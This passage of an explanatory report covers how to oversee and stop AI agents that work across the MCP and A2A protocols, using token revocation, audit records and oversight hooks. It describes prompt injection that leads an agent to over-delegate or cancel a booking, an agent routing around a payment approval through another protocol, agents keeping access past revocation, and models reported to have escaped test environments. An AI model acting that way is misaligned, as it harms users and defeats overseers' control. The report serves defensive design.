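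Most known MCP flaws are ordinary software errors. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers. Just over half were command injections, in which a program puts text from a request into a command without checking it, so an attacker can add commands. Programmers have known about this error for decades, but agents make it easier to trigger because a model that has read hostile text may itself put the dangerous text in the request.

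The number of MCP flaws is hard to determine. Shi and colleagues searched a US government database for "MCP" in February 2026 and judged 35 of 116 entries relevant. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) kept only 24 of 119 entries from a snapshot taken the same month, even though it counted client programs and shared libraries as well as servers. Because the abbreviation has other meanings, researchers have to sort the entries by hand, and they evidently use different criteria.

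The security record for A2A consists mostly of weaknesses that researchers found through analysis or laboratory tests. That may reflect its modest public use more than its safety.

### Surveys of public servers

Zhou and colleagues contacted 7,973 live MCP servers over the internet and found that 41% offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used a fixed password or key, and 30% used OAuth.

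In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 public servers and sent test requests to 414, of which 92% had no OAuth (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The comparable figure in Zhou and colleagues' survey is 70%. Their 41% figure is not comparable, because a server without OAuth may still require a password. The remaining gap is probably because Padilla could test only some of the servers and the two studies drew on different catalogues.

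Padilla found 68 flaws worth reporting, some based on indirect evidence. For example, one server took 11.9 seconds to answer a request instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested that it was trying to reach an internal address. Padilla also notes that earlier surveys covered as many as 67,057 catalogue entries without contacting a live server.

Many public servers expose little of value. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of those without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. Neither survey covers servers inside company networks, which may be better or worse protected than public ones.

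A server that requires a login can still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. They had started with 2,428 servers but could test only those that let an unknown client register automatically and that worked from outside, so the result may not hold for the rest. Automatic registration was the most common problem, with flaws on 115 of the 119. MCP servers offer it because their operators can't know in advance which agents will connect, but it also gives attackers a way in.

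### The NSA's guidance

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a two-year roadmap for automated laboratories, cites the NSA's May 2026 guide as evidence that the security of agent protocols lags behind their adoption. The guide concludes that MCP's security depends on the discipline of the people who implement it rather than on guarantees in the protocol.

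Three of its criticisms bear directly on oversight. MCP has no standard way to tell a server which operations a user's role permits, so an agent that should only read records may be able to delete them. After a user approves a server, it can gain new powers without further approval. Many implementations keep no logs, or record too little to reconstruct what happened.

The NSA recommends keeping public tools apart from sensitive data and running each tool in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited permissions. It advises signing messages, giving them an expiry time and treating every tool's output as untrusted. Logs should include the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where possible, a hash of the result. The agency also advises companies to scan their networks for MCP servers that staff have set up without permission.

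Most of this is standard advice for any software that accepts outside requests. The guide's more specific warning is that gateways that can parse MCP traffic are still immature, so companies should be cautious about using them for sensitive data.

The guide cites the November 2025 version of MCP. The current version has no protocol sessions, so an attacker can no longer steal an MCP session identifier, though applications can still create their own sessions.

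### Eleven principles, five protocols

In *AgentRFC* (March 2026), Zheng and Zhang compared five protocols against one list of security principles. They studied MCP, A2A, ANP (which they call the Agent Negotiation Protocol), one they call ACP-Cap, and ACP-Client, which connects code editors to coding agents.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identity | An agent must prove who it is before it can act |
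| Capability | A signature ties each list of skills or tools to the agent that published it |
| Delegation | An agent can't pass on more power than it had |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text can't change an agent's controlling instructions |
| Consent | A user explicitly approves sensitive operations before they run |
| Audit | Every operation produces a record |
| Safe failure | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
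| Credentials | Credentials stop working when a session closes |
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure and type |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover pausing, resuming and recovering from errors |
| Composition | Security holds when protocols are connected to each other |

Zheng and Zhang extracted the rules from each protocol's documents and noted whether each was required, recommended or optional. MCP's eight documents contained 37 rules. They then modeled the rules in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a series of states. A program searched every possible sequence of steps by companies, their environment and an attacker for one that broke a principle. The models were small, with two or three agents and two powers to delegate. In the second phase, the researchers replayed such sequences against real software in 42 tests.

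The models broke a principle in 33 of 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Many of these violations arise where a protocol has no rule on a matter that Zheng and Zhang think it should cover, so the total is not a count of exploitable flaws. A2A, for example, sets no limits on delegation. Other violations occur where an existing rule isn't followed. MCP requires servers to remove dangerous content from tool results, but Zheng and Zhang found that its official library did not do so.

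They classify MCP's consent rule as a recommendation and found no such rule in A2A. ACP-Client lets agents write files but doesn't require them to ask permission before running tools. A company's own safeguard can be bypassed if an agent can get the same job done through another protocol. Suppose the airline's software asks an employee for approval before its agent uses a payment tool over MCP. The agent might avoid that check by delegating the payment to another agent over A2A.

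MCP recommends that tokens expire but doesn't require a server to revoke them when a session closes. Zheng and Zhang describe revocation in A2A inconsistently, as unspecified in one passage and partly covered in another.

None of the protocols requires a complete audit trail. The test for this principle was also lenient, since it only compared the number of records with the number of messages. An agent that sent 50 messages and recorded each one only as "message sent", without a name or an amount, would pass.

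The results were worst when Zheng and Zhang connected protocols to each other. Of 21 checks on five combinations, 20 failed. In one case, hostile text in an MCP tool result passed through a bridge between the protocols and led an agent to use A2A to delegate more power than it had. The bridge's own actions appeared in neither protocol's audit records. The airline's agent in the rebooking example is such a bridge, because it uses both protocols.

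These findings need some caution. The paper's introduction reports that tests on real software confirmed violations, but a later section describes this testing as ongoing, and Zheng and Zhang are withholding details until they have told the software's makers. They cite MCP's first version, from November 2024, which had no login rules, but also mention rules added the following March, so it is unclear how many violations remain. Their models show which failures the rules allow but don't measure how often they occur.

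### How quickly repairs reach users

Defenders of common protocols argue that one fix can protect everyone. This works best for a service that a single company hosts. When Asana fixed its server, its customers had nothing to install. A fix to a shared library protects only the companies that update their copy.

The argument doesn't apply to most of the known MCP flaws, because they were in individual servers and each needed its own repair. Shi and colleagues found that these repairs took an average of 37 days from the first public report, and that the flaws still unrepaired had been public for an average of 92 days. Four of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable.

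Users then have to install the repair. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) studied npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that also distributes many MCP servers. For 83% of flaws, a repair was available before the flaw appeared in public databases, but many packages that relied on the faulty code kept using old versions long after. The paper cites an earlier finding that 64% of such dependencies were more than a year behind. These figures cover npm as a whole, and MCP developers may update faster.

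A flaw in a specification takes even longer to repair. If A2A's maintainers add an ownership rule for contexts, programmers must build it into six language toolkits, companies must update their products, and some partners will run the old version in the meantime. Ghumare warns that new versions of the six toolkits don't come out at the same time.

Another argument is that many people can inspect one public specification, while few outsiders ever examine a private connector. People already do such inspections, and cheaply. One run of Lotfi and colleagues' analysis of A2A cost $41 in AI model fees. Padilla has also released a free program that can test any MCP server. But attackers can read the same specification and use the same program, and Shi and colleagues note that standardisation makes it easier to write one attack that works on many servers. Individual servers also get much less attention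 than the specification, and the NSA warns that many popular ones no longer have maintainers.

Common authentication should help too, since companies can use a well-tested standard instead of inventing their own. But MCP's makers have tightened its login rules several times since March 2025, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these frequent changes may help explain why so many servers don't comply. No survey compares MCP servers with custom connectors, which are hard to find because they share no recognisable format. Knight's tests of health apps suggest that custom connectors could be just as badly protected.

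Defenders may be able to protect agents without waiting for every server's maker to fix its flaws. Shi and colleagues added security warnings to tool descriptions and had the model reconsider each call before making it. The success rate of their attacks fell from 57% to 0.04%. Without the reconsideration step, even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw reduced the rate to 10%. Some of the effect may therefore come from general caution, which could also make an agent refuse legitimate work. The tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and assumed an honest server, whereas a malicious one could write its own descriptions.

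A gateway can be faster still, because a company can use it to block every call to a flawed tool on the day it learns of the problem. With custom code, engineers might have to change 20 connectors, one for each agent. But the company has to know which servers its agents use, and that list can go out of date quickly. Of the 464 public servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of tests, 42% had disappeared three days later.

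## Can a chain of connected agents be stopped?

A company that blocks a flawed tool at its gateway stops its own agents from using it, but any job it has already handed to another company continues there. Suppose the airline's agent is again arranging the payment itself, and the traveller's bank texts her about a $1,400 charge. She presses "stop" in the travel company's app. To prevent the charge, her instruction has to pass from the travel company's agent to the airline's agent and then to the payment firm's agent before the money moves.

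### One stop order, three companies

The travel company's agent sends the airline's agent a request like this, simplified:

```json
{
  "method": "CancelTask",
  "params": {"id": "task-7c2"}
}
```

Under the A2A specification, the airline's agent should try to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The agent can return the task marked as cancelled, or an error if it can't be cancelled, perhaps because it has already finished.

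By now the airline's agent has opened a second task, task-p88, with the payment firm. The travel company can't cancel task-p88 because it isn't the client for that task and doesn't know its identifier. Only the airline's agent can, and A2A doesn't require an agent that receives a cancellation to cancel the work it has given to other agents. The airline's agent could therefore truthfully report task-7c2 as cancelled while the payment firm still charges the card.

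Inside the payment firm, the agent charges the card by calling a tool over MCP. In MCP's November 2025 version, a client cancels an ordinary call by sending a notification, and the server doesn't reply. The server should stop work, but it may ignore the notification if the call has finished or can't be cancelled. That version also had an experimental kind of task for slow calls. A server that accepts a cancellation must mark the task as cancelled and keep that label even if the work finishes. The label therefore shows that the server accepted the cancellation, but not whether the work stopped. The doctors in Spokane were in a similar position when the hospital's system accepted their orders.

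Neither protocol reverses anything. If the charge has gone through, someone has to request a refund as a new job.

All of this also assumes somebody gives the order promptly. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order from the officer who should have given it.

### Cancelling a task or withdrawing authority

Cancelling task-7c2 ends only that task, and the airline's agent still holds a valid token that lets it act for the traveller. If the agent misunderstands the cancellation, it could open a new task and try the charge again.

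Revocation withdraws the token. The airline's agent can keep searching for seats, but the payment firm should refuse its next request for money. This works even if the airline's agent is faulty or hostile, because the refusal comes from the payment firm. Revocation is therefore the stronger tool against an agent that no longer follows orders, provided the payment firm knows the token has been revoked.

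The payment firm may well not know that the travel company has revoked a token. Many tokens carry their own expiry time and a signature, so the firm can check them without contacting the company that issued them. A token revoked a minute ago still has a valid signature. OAuth's revocation standard lets a client tell the issuer that a token should no longer work, but doesn't define how the issuer tells every service that might accept it. Token exchange also doesn't link an agent's old token to its new one, so revoking the old one doesn't automatically affect the new one. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP doesn't fill this gap.

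### Four tokens of 15 minutes each

Suppose every token in the chain lasts 15 minutes. The traveller withdraws her permission at 2:00 p.m., moments after the travel company's agent got its token, and nobody tells the other companies. In the worst case, each agent waits until its token is about to expire, then exchanges it for a new one that lasts a full 15 minutes.

| Token | Who uses it | Latest expiry if each token gets 15 minutes | Latest expiry if no token may outlast its parent |
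|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel company's agent | 2:15 | 2:15 |
| 2 | Airline's agent | 2:30 | 2:15 |
| 3 | Payment firm's agent | 2:45 | 2:15 |
| 4 | Payment firm's card-charging tool | 3:00 | 2:15 |

The last token can stay valid for up to an hour after the traveller withdrew her permission. A chain of *n* tokens that each last *T* minutes can outlive a revocation by up to *nT* minutes. If a new token can't outlast the one it came from, the limit is *T*, however long the chain. With that limit, which is 15 minutes here, an agent that can make a charge every ten seconds could make 90 charges after the revocation instead of 360. If the agent can also renew its own token without a check, it can keep its access indefinitely.

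The rule makes long jobs less convenient. A rebooking that takes 40 minutes would need three successive tokens from the original issuer instead of one. But each renewal is a safeguard because it gives the issuer a chance to refuse.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a design by engineers from companies including Google, Amazon and IBM, recommends much shorter-lived delegation tokens, lasting seconds to minutes. It also recommends that revoking any delegation invalidate every delegation further down the chain, through either a central revocation service or revocation messages. Services would subscribe to these messages and stop accepting revoked tokens immediately. The paper reports no tests of how quickly this works.

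A central service is easiest to arrange inside one company. For chains that include outside agents, the Coalition for Secure AI asks much less of a company, which should at least limit the powers it delegates and how long they last. If the travel company cuts its own token to one minute but the other companies keep issuing full 15-minute tokens, the last token can still work for 46 minutes after the revocation (1 + 15 + 15 + 15). The travel company's shorter limit is fully effective only if the airline and the payment firm respect the expiry time they receive.

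### Checking at every use

Alternatively, the payment firm can ask the issuer about a token each time an agent presents it. OAuth has a standard for this, token introspection. The payment firm sends the token to the issuer, which replies that the token is active or inactive. A revocation then takes effect at the next request, as long as the token records its link to the traveller's original permission. If the payment firm asks only about the newest token, and the airline's server issued that token without recording where its authority came from, the answer may still be "active".

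If each call requires a 50-millisecond check, the checks for a job with 200 calls take ten seconds in total. That delay hardly matters for a rebooking, but it would for a share trade.

Dependence on the issuer is probably the bigger drawback. An issuer that is unreachable 0.1% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If a job needs three such issuers and they fail independently, there are about 26 hours a year when at least one is down. The issuer also learns when and where the traveller's agents use her token, which adds to the privacy problem that shared identifiers create.

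The payment firm can ask the issuer less often by reusing each answer for, say, 30 seconds, but then a revoked token can work for another 30 seconds. It could also check small charges by expiry time alone and ask the issuer only about large ones. Most companies would probably want a mixture like this, since a wrong seat search does far less damage than a wrong payment.

When the issuer doesn't respond to a check on whether a token has been revoked, the payment firm can accept or refuse the token. Accepting it lets an attacker keep a revoked token working by blocking the check, while refusing it means an outage stops legitimate agents too. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers refusal for highly capable agents, and says the gateway must have a safe fallback, such as halting the agent or passing its decisions to a person.

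### The October 2026 guidance

US agencies published their own advice on stopping agents on 16 October 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models got out of their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI.) The guidance "may also apply to deployers", such as the airline. NSA (2026) went further when it announced the document and strongly encouraged every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices.

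| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
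| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The guidance covers "control incidents" and near-misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that nobody instructed and that break its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Under the guidance, an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The $1,400 charge could therefore be a control incident if the airline's agent ignored the $200 limit by itself, but it would be an ordinary cyberattack if hostile text in a fare listing caused it. To classify the charge, the companies would need to know its cause, which their logs may not show.

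NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" before they need them. They also advise companies to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios and to automate enforcement. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Executive review suits a training run better than a card payment, which could be complete before an executive can review it.

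*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists evidence before shutdown and presents the two as a sequence. But it tells companies to consult all ten of its practices continuously, so they don't have to finish analysing the evidence before they stop a payment agent, which could empty an account in the meantime. The order does highlight a real danger, because a hasty shutdown can destroy evidence. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt a package store in July, they unknowingly erased the message board that the company's agents had been using. A company could avoid this by first cutting off an agent's network access and credentials, while keeping its memory and files.

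Companies should coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face might have used such a channel during the July attack if it had known whose agents were responsible. In the rebooking chain, the bank could use one to warn the airline about the charge.

The practices fit a single operator that controls its agents and the machines they run on. They don't specify which of three companies should stop a shared job, or how quickly the others must stop too. NIST knows that this work is unfinished. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November summary of a meeting with more than 400 participants, includes evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users in its list of future work.

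### Work left half done

A stop order can do harm even when everyone obeys it. Suppose the airline cancelled the traveller's flight and gave her a seat on Saturday. To move her to Thursday, the airline's agent holds a Thursday seat, gives up the Saturday one, has the card charged and issues a new ticket. If the order arrives after the agent gives up the Saturday seat but before it issues the new ticket, she could be left without a ticket for either day.

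| Last step finished before the stop | Where the traveller stands |
|---|---|
| Thursday seat held | She still has the Saturday seat, and the hold expires by itself. |
| Saturday seat given up | She has no ticket, and the Saturday flight may fill up. |
| Card charged | She has paid for a ticket she doesn't have. |
| New ticket issued | She can travel, but may need a refund. |

Stopping the chain midway leaves her worse off than stopping it at the start, and perhaps worse off than letting it finish. The airline could reduce the risk by giving up the Saturday seat last. The payment firm could place a hold on the money first and collect it only once the ticket exists, because releasing a hold is easier than refunding a payment.

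Database engineers have a more general method. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in *Sagas* (1987) that each step of a long job should have a matching step that undoes it. If the job stops, software runs the undo steps in reverse order. But some actions can't be undone. The airline can cancel a ticket, but once the travel company's agent or anyone else has read a passport number, no later step can reverse that.

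Revocation can get in the way of this repair. Once the traveller's token stops working, the airline's agent may no longer have permission to release the money or restore her Saturday seat. The Coalition for Secure AI allows a grace period for operations in progress, but favours quick revocation where the risk is high. If the agent is compromised, a grace period gives the attacker more time. A narrower solution would be a separate token that permits only refunds and releases. Companies can also stop only part of what an agent does. In the coalition's example of an agent that processes invoices, staff who see a suspicious rise in payments can turn off automatic payment and require a person to approve each payment, while the agent continues to read invoices.

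### Stop orders from the wrong people

A stop function can also be used to attack a company. If anyone could cancel a task by sending its identifier, a rival could cancel the airline's rebookings. The airline's agent therefore has to check that a cancellation comes from the client that created the task. OAuth's revocation standard similarly requires the issuer to confirm that a token belongs to the client asking to revoke it.

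These checks don't help if an attacker steals the travel company's credentials or tricks its agent. A hotel's web page could include the sentence "The customer has cancelled this trip", and an agent that read it might cancel her flight. Software can prevent some of this by accepting stop orders only from the traveller's app or an authorised member of staff, and never from text an agent has read.

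If services refuse every token they can't check, an attacker could stop every agent that depends on a token issuer by disabling the issuer, without forging anything. An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic shutdown can also cause one on purpose. The monitors that trigger these shutdowns are often AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, Johnson reported.

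Stricter checks on who may stop a job make abuse harder, but they delay genuine stop orders. The traveller has no account with the payment firm, so the firm may be unable to verify a stop order that comes directly from her. One compromise is to make pausing easier than cancelling. The payment firm could hold the charge for ten minutes on anyone's plausible warning, and cancel it only when the airline or the cardholder's bank confirms. An attacker could still make the traveller lose her Thursday seat by sending repeated warnings, since the airline won't hold it indefinitely, so the payment firm would have to limit how many pauses one source can request.

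## Which oversight functions should agent standards include?

The payment firm can decide by itself how many pauses to accept from one source, but it can't find out who approved a charge, or make the airline's agent pass on a stop order, unless the messages between the companies allow for it. An oversight hook is a feature of a protocol that lets someone observe, record, check or stop an exchange. MCP and A2A already have some hooks, most of them optional, and several researchers have proposed more.

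### Six dimensions and a score out of 12

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols for six features: membership (who may join a group of agents), deliberation (structured argument), voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit log that reveals any changes made to it. A protocol scores 2 for each feature its specification fully defines, 1 for partial coverage and 0 for none. One of the five, ERC-8004, is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

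| Protocol | Partial coverage | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Membership, audit | 2 |

These scores depend heavily on which items were chosen, so they may be less alarming than they look. Kang and Diponegoro drew their list partly from parliamentary procedure and from theories of how communities make decisions. Their example, which needs all six items, is a committee of five agents that must decide together whether a system's design meets compliance rules. One agent challenges the design, the agents vote in secret, and the decision goes to a vice-president if their average confidence is below 0.6.

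Voting and dissent account for four of the 12 points, but most delegated jobs need neither. In the rebooking chain, the traveller has already decided what she wants, so the three agents have nothing to vote on. If the payment firm's agent flags $1,400 as too much, it should hold the charge, because a record of its dissent would be little use if the money had gone.

The list also omits much of what an overseer needs. Its closest item to stopping an agent is removing a member from a group, and it classes proof of identity as a coordination matter that existing protocols already address. A protocol could score 12 and still let a cancelled charge go through.

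Some of the scoring is uneven too. MCP gets a point for audit because its sessions keep state and its tools return structured results. A2A gets no point, although it gives every task an identifier, a state and a history. MCP dropped its sessions the month after the assessment. ACP has its own row, although it merged into A2A in August 2025. Kang and Diponegoro write that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A, but the developer documentation of T-Systems, a German IT company, describes a platform whose Agent Cards require one called "governed-execution". That extension may be newer than the paper.

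### Asking a person

The zero that every protocol gets for human escalation is the score most open to dispute. Kang and Diponegoro define human escalation as having both conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a human. A2A has a mechanism. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a developer reference page, defines the input-required state as one in which an agent needs "additional user input to proceed". The auth-required state covers missing authorisation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project for connecting agents, shows a task paused in that state with the message that restarting a payments service "requires approval".

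Kang and Diponegoro don't discuss either state. They mention elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question during a tool call, but dismiss it as merely a way to collect input. By their own rules, a protocol that has a mechanism but no conditions should get partial credit, which would raise A2A and MCP to 2 points each.

Their underlying complaint is sound, though. Neither protocol specifies which decisions must go to a person, and A2A doesn't guarantee that a person answers. AG2's *Advanced*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, explains that when a remote A2A agent asks for input, the toolkit calls a function in the client's code and sends back whatever it returns. The guide's example waits for someone to type a reply, but a developer could write a function that always returns "yes". The airline would see the same valid answer in both cases. The toolkit also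 leaves the question out of the final response, so someone who reads only that response won't know the remote agent asked for input.

MCP is stricter about what the user sees. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to make clear which server is asking and to offer ways to decline or cancel. Model Context Protocol (2025), the first version of the feature, only recommended this. The official Ruby library, documented by Model Context Protocol, gives the server one of three answers: accept, decline or cancel. Separating "decline" from "cancel" is useful to an overseer, because a traveller who cancels by closing the window hasn't refused the $140 charge.

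Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the client shows a form and returns the answers. In URL mode, it asks for consent to open a web page, such as a payment page. URL mode is better for approving a charge because the traveller can deal directly with the payment firm, and no agent in between can change the amount or answer for her.

MCP and A2A both let an agent skip the pause for human input. An MCP server can't use elicitation to ask the user for input if the client doesn't support it. An A2A agent may reply with a plain message instead of opening a task, as A2A's *Life of a Task* explains, and a plain message has no state to pause. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* advises developers to reserve tasks for work that is long, needs an audit or may need input along the way. Skipping the task is sensible for a one-line summary, but a standard could require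 one for any job that spends money or can't be undone.

### Nine hooks

The failures in hospitals, air defence and agent systems suggest nine hooks.

| Hook | Failure it answers | Field or message | Who fills it in | Who can check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agent identity | An impostor's Agent Card, or an agent logged in as a person | A signed card and the agent's own credential | The company that runs the agent | Anyone with that company's public key | Issuing and replacing keys |
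| Delegation chain | The payment firm can't tell who authorised a charge | A token naming the person, each agent and the limits | The servers that issue tokens | The service that receives the token | Agreeing which issuers to trust |
| Trace identifier | Nothing links the airline's task to the payment firm's | One code in every message | The first agent, and the others copy it | An investigator with both companies' logs | Some loss of privacy |
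| Minimum event record | A log that says only "message sent" | Agent, person, action, amount, result, time, trace code, parent task | Software the agent can't alter | An auditor comparing both sides' records | Storage and privacy |
| Provenance and sensitivity labels | Three agents repeat one outdated fare, or pass on a passport number | Source, time of retrieval, permitted uses | Whoever supplies the data | The recipient can check the signature, but only the source can confirm the facts | New labels whenever an agent rewrites the data |
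| Pause for a human decision | An irreversible action based on a misreading | A paused task, a question and a signed answer | The agent asks and a named person answers | The service about to act | People's time |
| Stop and revocation | Work continues at another company after a cancellation | An order that every agent must pass on, and a reply from each | The person or company that gave out the work | The sender, from the replies | Half-finished jobs and false stop orders |
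| Signal that monitoring has failed | A blank screen that looks like a quiet day | A regular "still watching" message with a count of events | The monitor | The company that relies on it | False alarms |
| Incident contact | A victim can't find out whose agent is responsible | An address with staff behind it | The company that runs the agent | Anyone who sends a test message | Staff on call |

A few fields in the event record need to be mandatory, unlike the patient field in HL7's audit format, which is optional. For agents, designers are probably most likely to forget the parent task field, which would have linked task-7c2 at the airline to task-p88 at the payment firm.

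Storing the records is a minor expense. If each record takes 2 kilobytes and a company's agents produce 10 million events a day, a year of records takes up about 7.3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. Privacy is a larger concern, because the records could reveal where millions of people travelled and what they spent.

Provenance labels would help most with shared errors. If three agents confirm a fare and the source on all three labels is the same price list, the travel company knows it has only one piece of evidence. But, as with NATO's labels, an author can choose the wrong label, and every summary needs a new one.

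Most proposals lack a signal that monitoring has failed, perhaps because it is so simple. Suppose the travel company's gateway sends its control room a message every 30 seconds with the number of events recorded so far. If three in a row fail to arrive, staff know within about 90 seconds that their screen is out of date. If the messages arrive but the count hasn't risen since noon, the gateway may have lost its feed. The crew of the Gettysburg had no equivalent warning about their faulty IFF. The signal doesn't measure how well a monitor recognises misconduct, so the company should also send harmless test events that ought to trigger an alert.

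An incident contact is the easiest oversight function to add. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which lists A2A's fields, doesn't mark even the name of an agent's provider as required. Since 2022, websites have had a standard text file for publishing a security contact, called security.txt, which must include an expiry date so that readers can spot an abandoned file. Agent Cards could include a contact and an expiry date in the same way. The standard should also include a field for the hours when someone is on duty, because an automatic reply wouldn't help a bank trying to stop a fraud at 3 a.m.

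### An example message

A2A allows new fields through extensions. An agent declares an extension on its Agent Card, using a web address to identify it, and the extension's data goes into a metadata section of each message. In the following illustration, which uses an invented extension, the airline's agent asks the payment firm's agent for the $140.

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-311",
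    "extensions": ["https://standards.example/oversight/v1"],
    "parts": [
      {"data": {"action": "card_charge", "currency": "USD", "amount": "140.00"}}
    ],
    "metadata": {
      "https://standards.example/oversight/v1": {
        "trace": "7d3e9a10c45b4f6288ab19e07f5c21d4",
        "parentTask": "task-7c2",
        "source": {"fare": "airline-price-list", "retrieved": "2026-12-08T14:03:10Z"},
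        "sensitivity": {"class": "payment", "mayStoreInMemory": false},
        "askPerson": {"ifAmountAbove": "200.00", "who": "traveller-381"},
        "stopOrders": {"acceptFrom": ["traveller-381", "travel-agent-17"], "passOn": true},
        "monitor": {"lastSignal": "2026-12-08T14:03:55Z", "everySeconds": 30},
        "incidentContact": "https://airline.example/agent-incidents"
      }
    }
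  }
}
```

The amount has its own field, so the payment firm's software can compare it with a limit without interpreting a sentence. If the airline's agent had written 1,400.00, the software could have changed the task's status to input-required before any money moved. The incident contact is in the message because an agent that only sends requests doesn't need an Agent Card.

Three of the hooks are not in the metadata. The airline agent's identity and the delegation chain, along with the $200 limit, belong in a signed token sent with the message. If the limit were only in the metadata, the airline's agent could raise it. AGNTCY cites A2A's guidance that agents should treat extension data from outsiders as untrusted and that no extension may bypass an agent's main security controls. The event record is not in the metadata either, because each company writes its own from these fields.

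The payment firm can still act on untrusted fields if it uses them only to make its rules stricter. For example, it can accept a request to ask the traveller about charges above $200 if its own threshold is higher. If its own threshold is $100, it should ignore that request. The list of people who may stop the job needs more care, since an attacker who added a name to it could cancel the traveller's booking. The firm should accept only names that also appear in the token.

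### Missing and false fields

A gateway between two companies can remove these fields. According to Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements*, the manual for a commercial gateway, an operator can require an A2A extension, allow it, silently strip it or reject any message that contains it. The gateway passes unknown extensions through by default. An operator who strips them for a good reason, such as keeping customers' data inside the company, might accidentally remove the trace code too.

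A signature only partly solves this. It lets the payment firm detect a changed field, but if the gateway strips the whole extension, including the signature, the message looks like one from an agent that never used the extension. To guard against this, the firm would have to reject every message without the extension, which it can do using the same kind of gateway. It would then lose any customer whose software is out of date.

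A false field may be worse than a missing one, because staff will rely on it. The airline's agent could name its price list as the source of a fare it had invented, just as GuardDog wrote "treatment" on requests for medical records. The best defence is for someone else to fill in the field. For example, the price list's server could sign each fare it returns, and the airline's agent would pass on the signature. For facts that only the airline knows, such as whether its monitor is working, the payment firm has to take the airline's word or rely on an outside inspection.

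The payment firm also needs evidence that the traveller herself approved the payment. Many European banks already ask customers to confirm online payments in the bank's app, which uses a key stored on the customer's phone. An approval for exactly $140, signed with such a key, is strong evidence. But it doesn't show that she read the screen, and someone who gets 20 requests a day may approve them all.

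### Two proposed designs

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of identity and trust rules that companies could add to MCP, A2A and other protocols. The rules have four layers: identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. A registry issues each agent a signed identity card that names its developer, the exact version of its code, its operator and the setting where it runs. Someone who stole the operator's password still could not pass off different code as the original. The card also states the maximum permissions the agent may ever have.

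When two agents meet, each proves that it holds the key to its card. Their session then gets only the permissions that both agents have and that the second agent's own policy allows:

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(A) ∩ *S*(B)

The symbol ∩ means "what the sets have in common". The rule is safe, but it fits some kinds of delegation badly. The travel company uses the airline's agent because its own agent can't issue tickets. If issuing a ticket counts as a permission, the shared set excludes it, so the airline's agent can't do the job. Zou and colleagues' examples of permissions are more basic, such as reading files or fetching data from a network. Both agents may well have those permissions, but then the rule doesn't enforce the $200 limit.

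InterSAGE provides a stronger way to stop agents, at least inside one company. An agent can create a child agent with fewer permissions and a card that expires no later than its own. Revoking the parent's card also revokes every descendant's card. But the design doesn't allow delegation between organisations, so the travel company's agent can't be the parent of the airline's. Revoking the travel company's agent would end its part in the job but leave the other two companies' agents with valid cards.

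For the audit trail, a protected component called the kernel holds the agent's private key and signs each entry. The entry lists the action, its inputs and result, the session, the time and a hash of the previous entry. A manipulated agent can't access the key to rewrite its history. The kernel protects well against faked tool calls like those in OpenAI's tests if it records the calls that pass through it, but much less if it signs whatever the agent reports.

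SMCP, by Hou and colleagues, is narrower, since it adds security to MCP's tool calls. Every call carries a "security context", which includes one identifier for the user's whole task, the chain of people and agents who authorised the call, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A policy engine uses this to permit the call, refuse it, or permit it with conditions such as hiding personal details. A company could, for example, allow a sensitive tool only when the risk is below "medium" and a verified human is in the chain.

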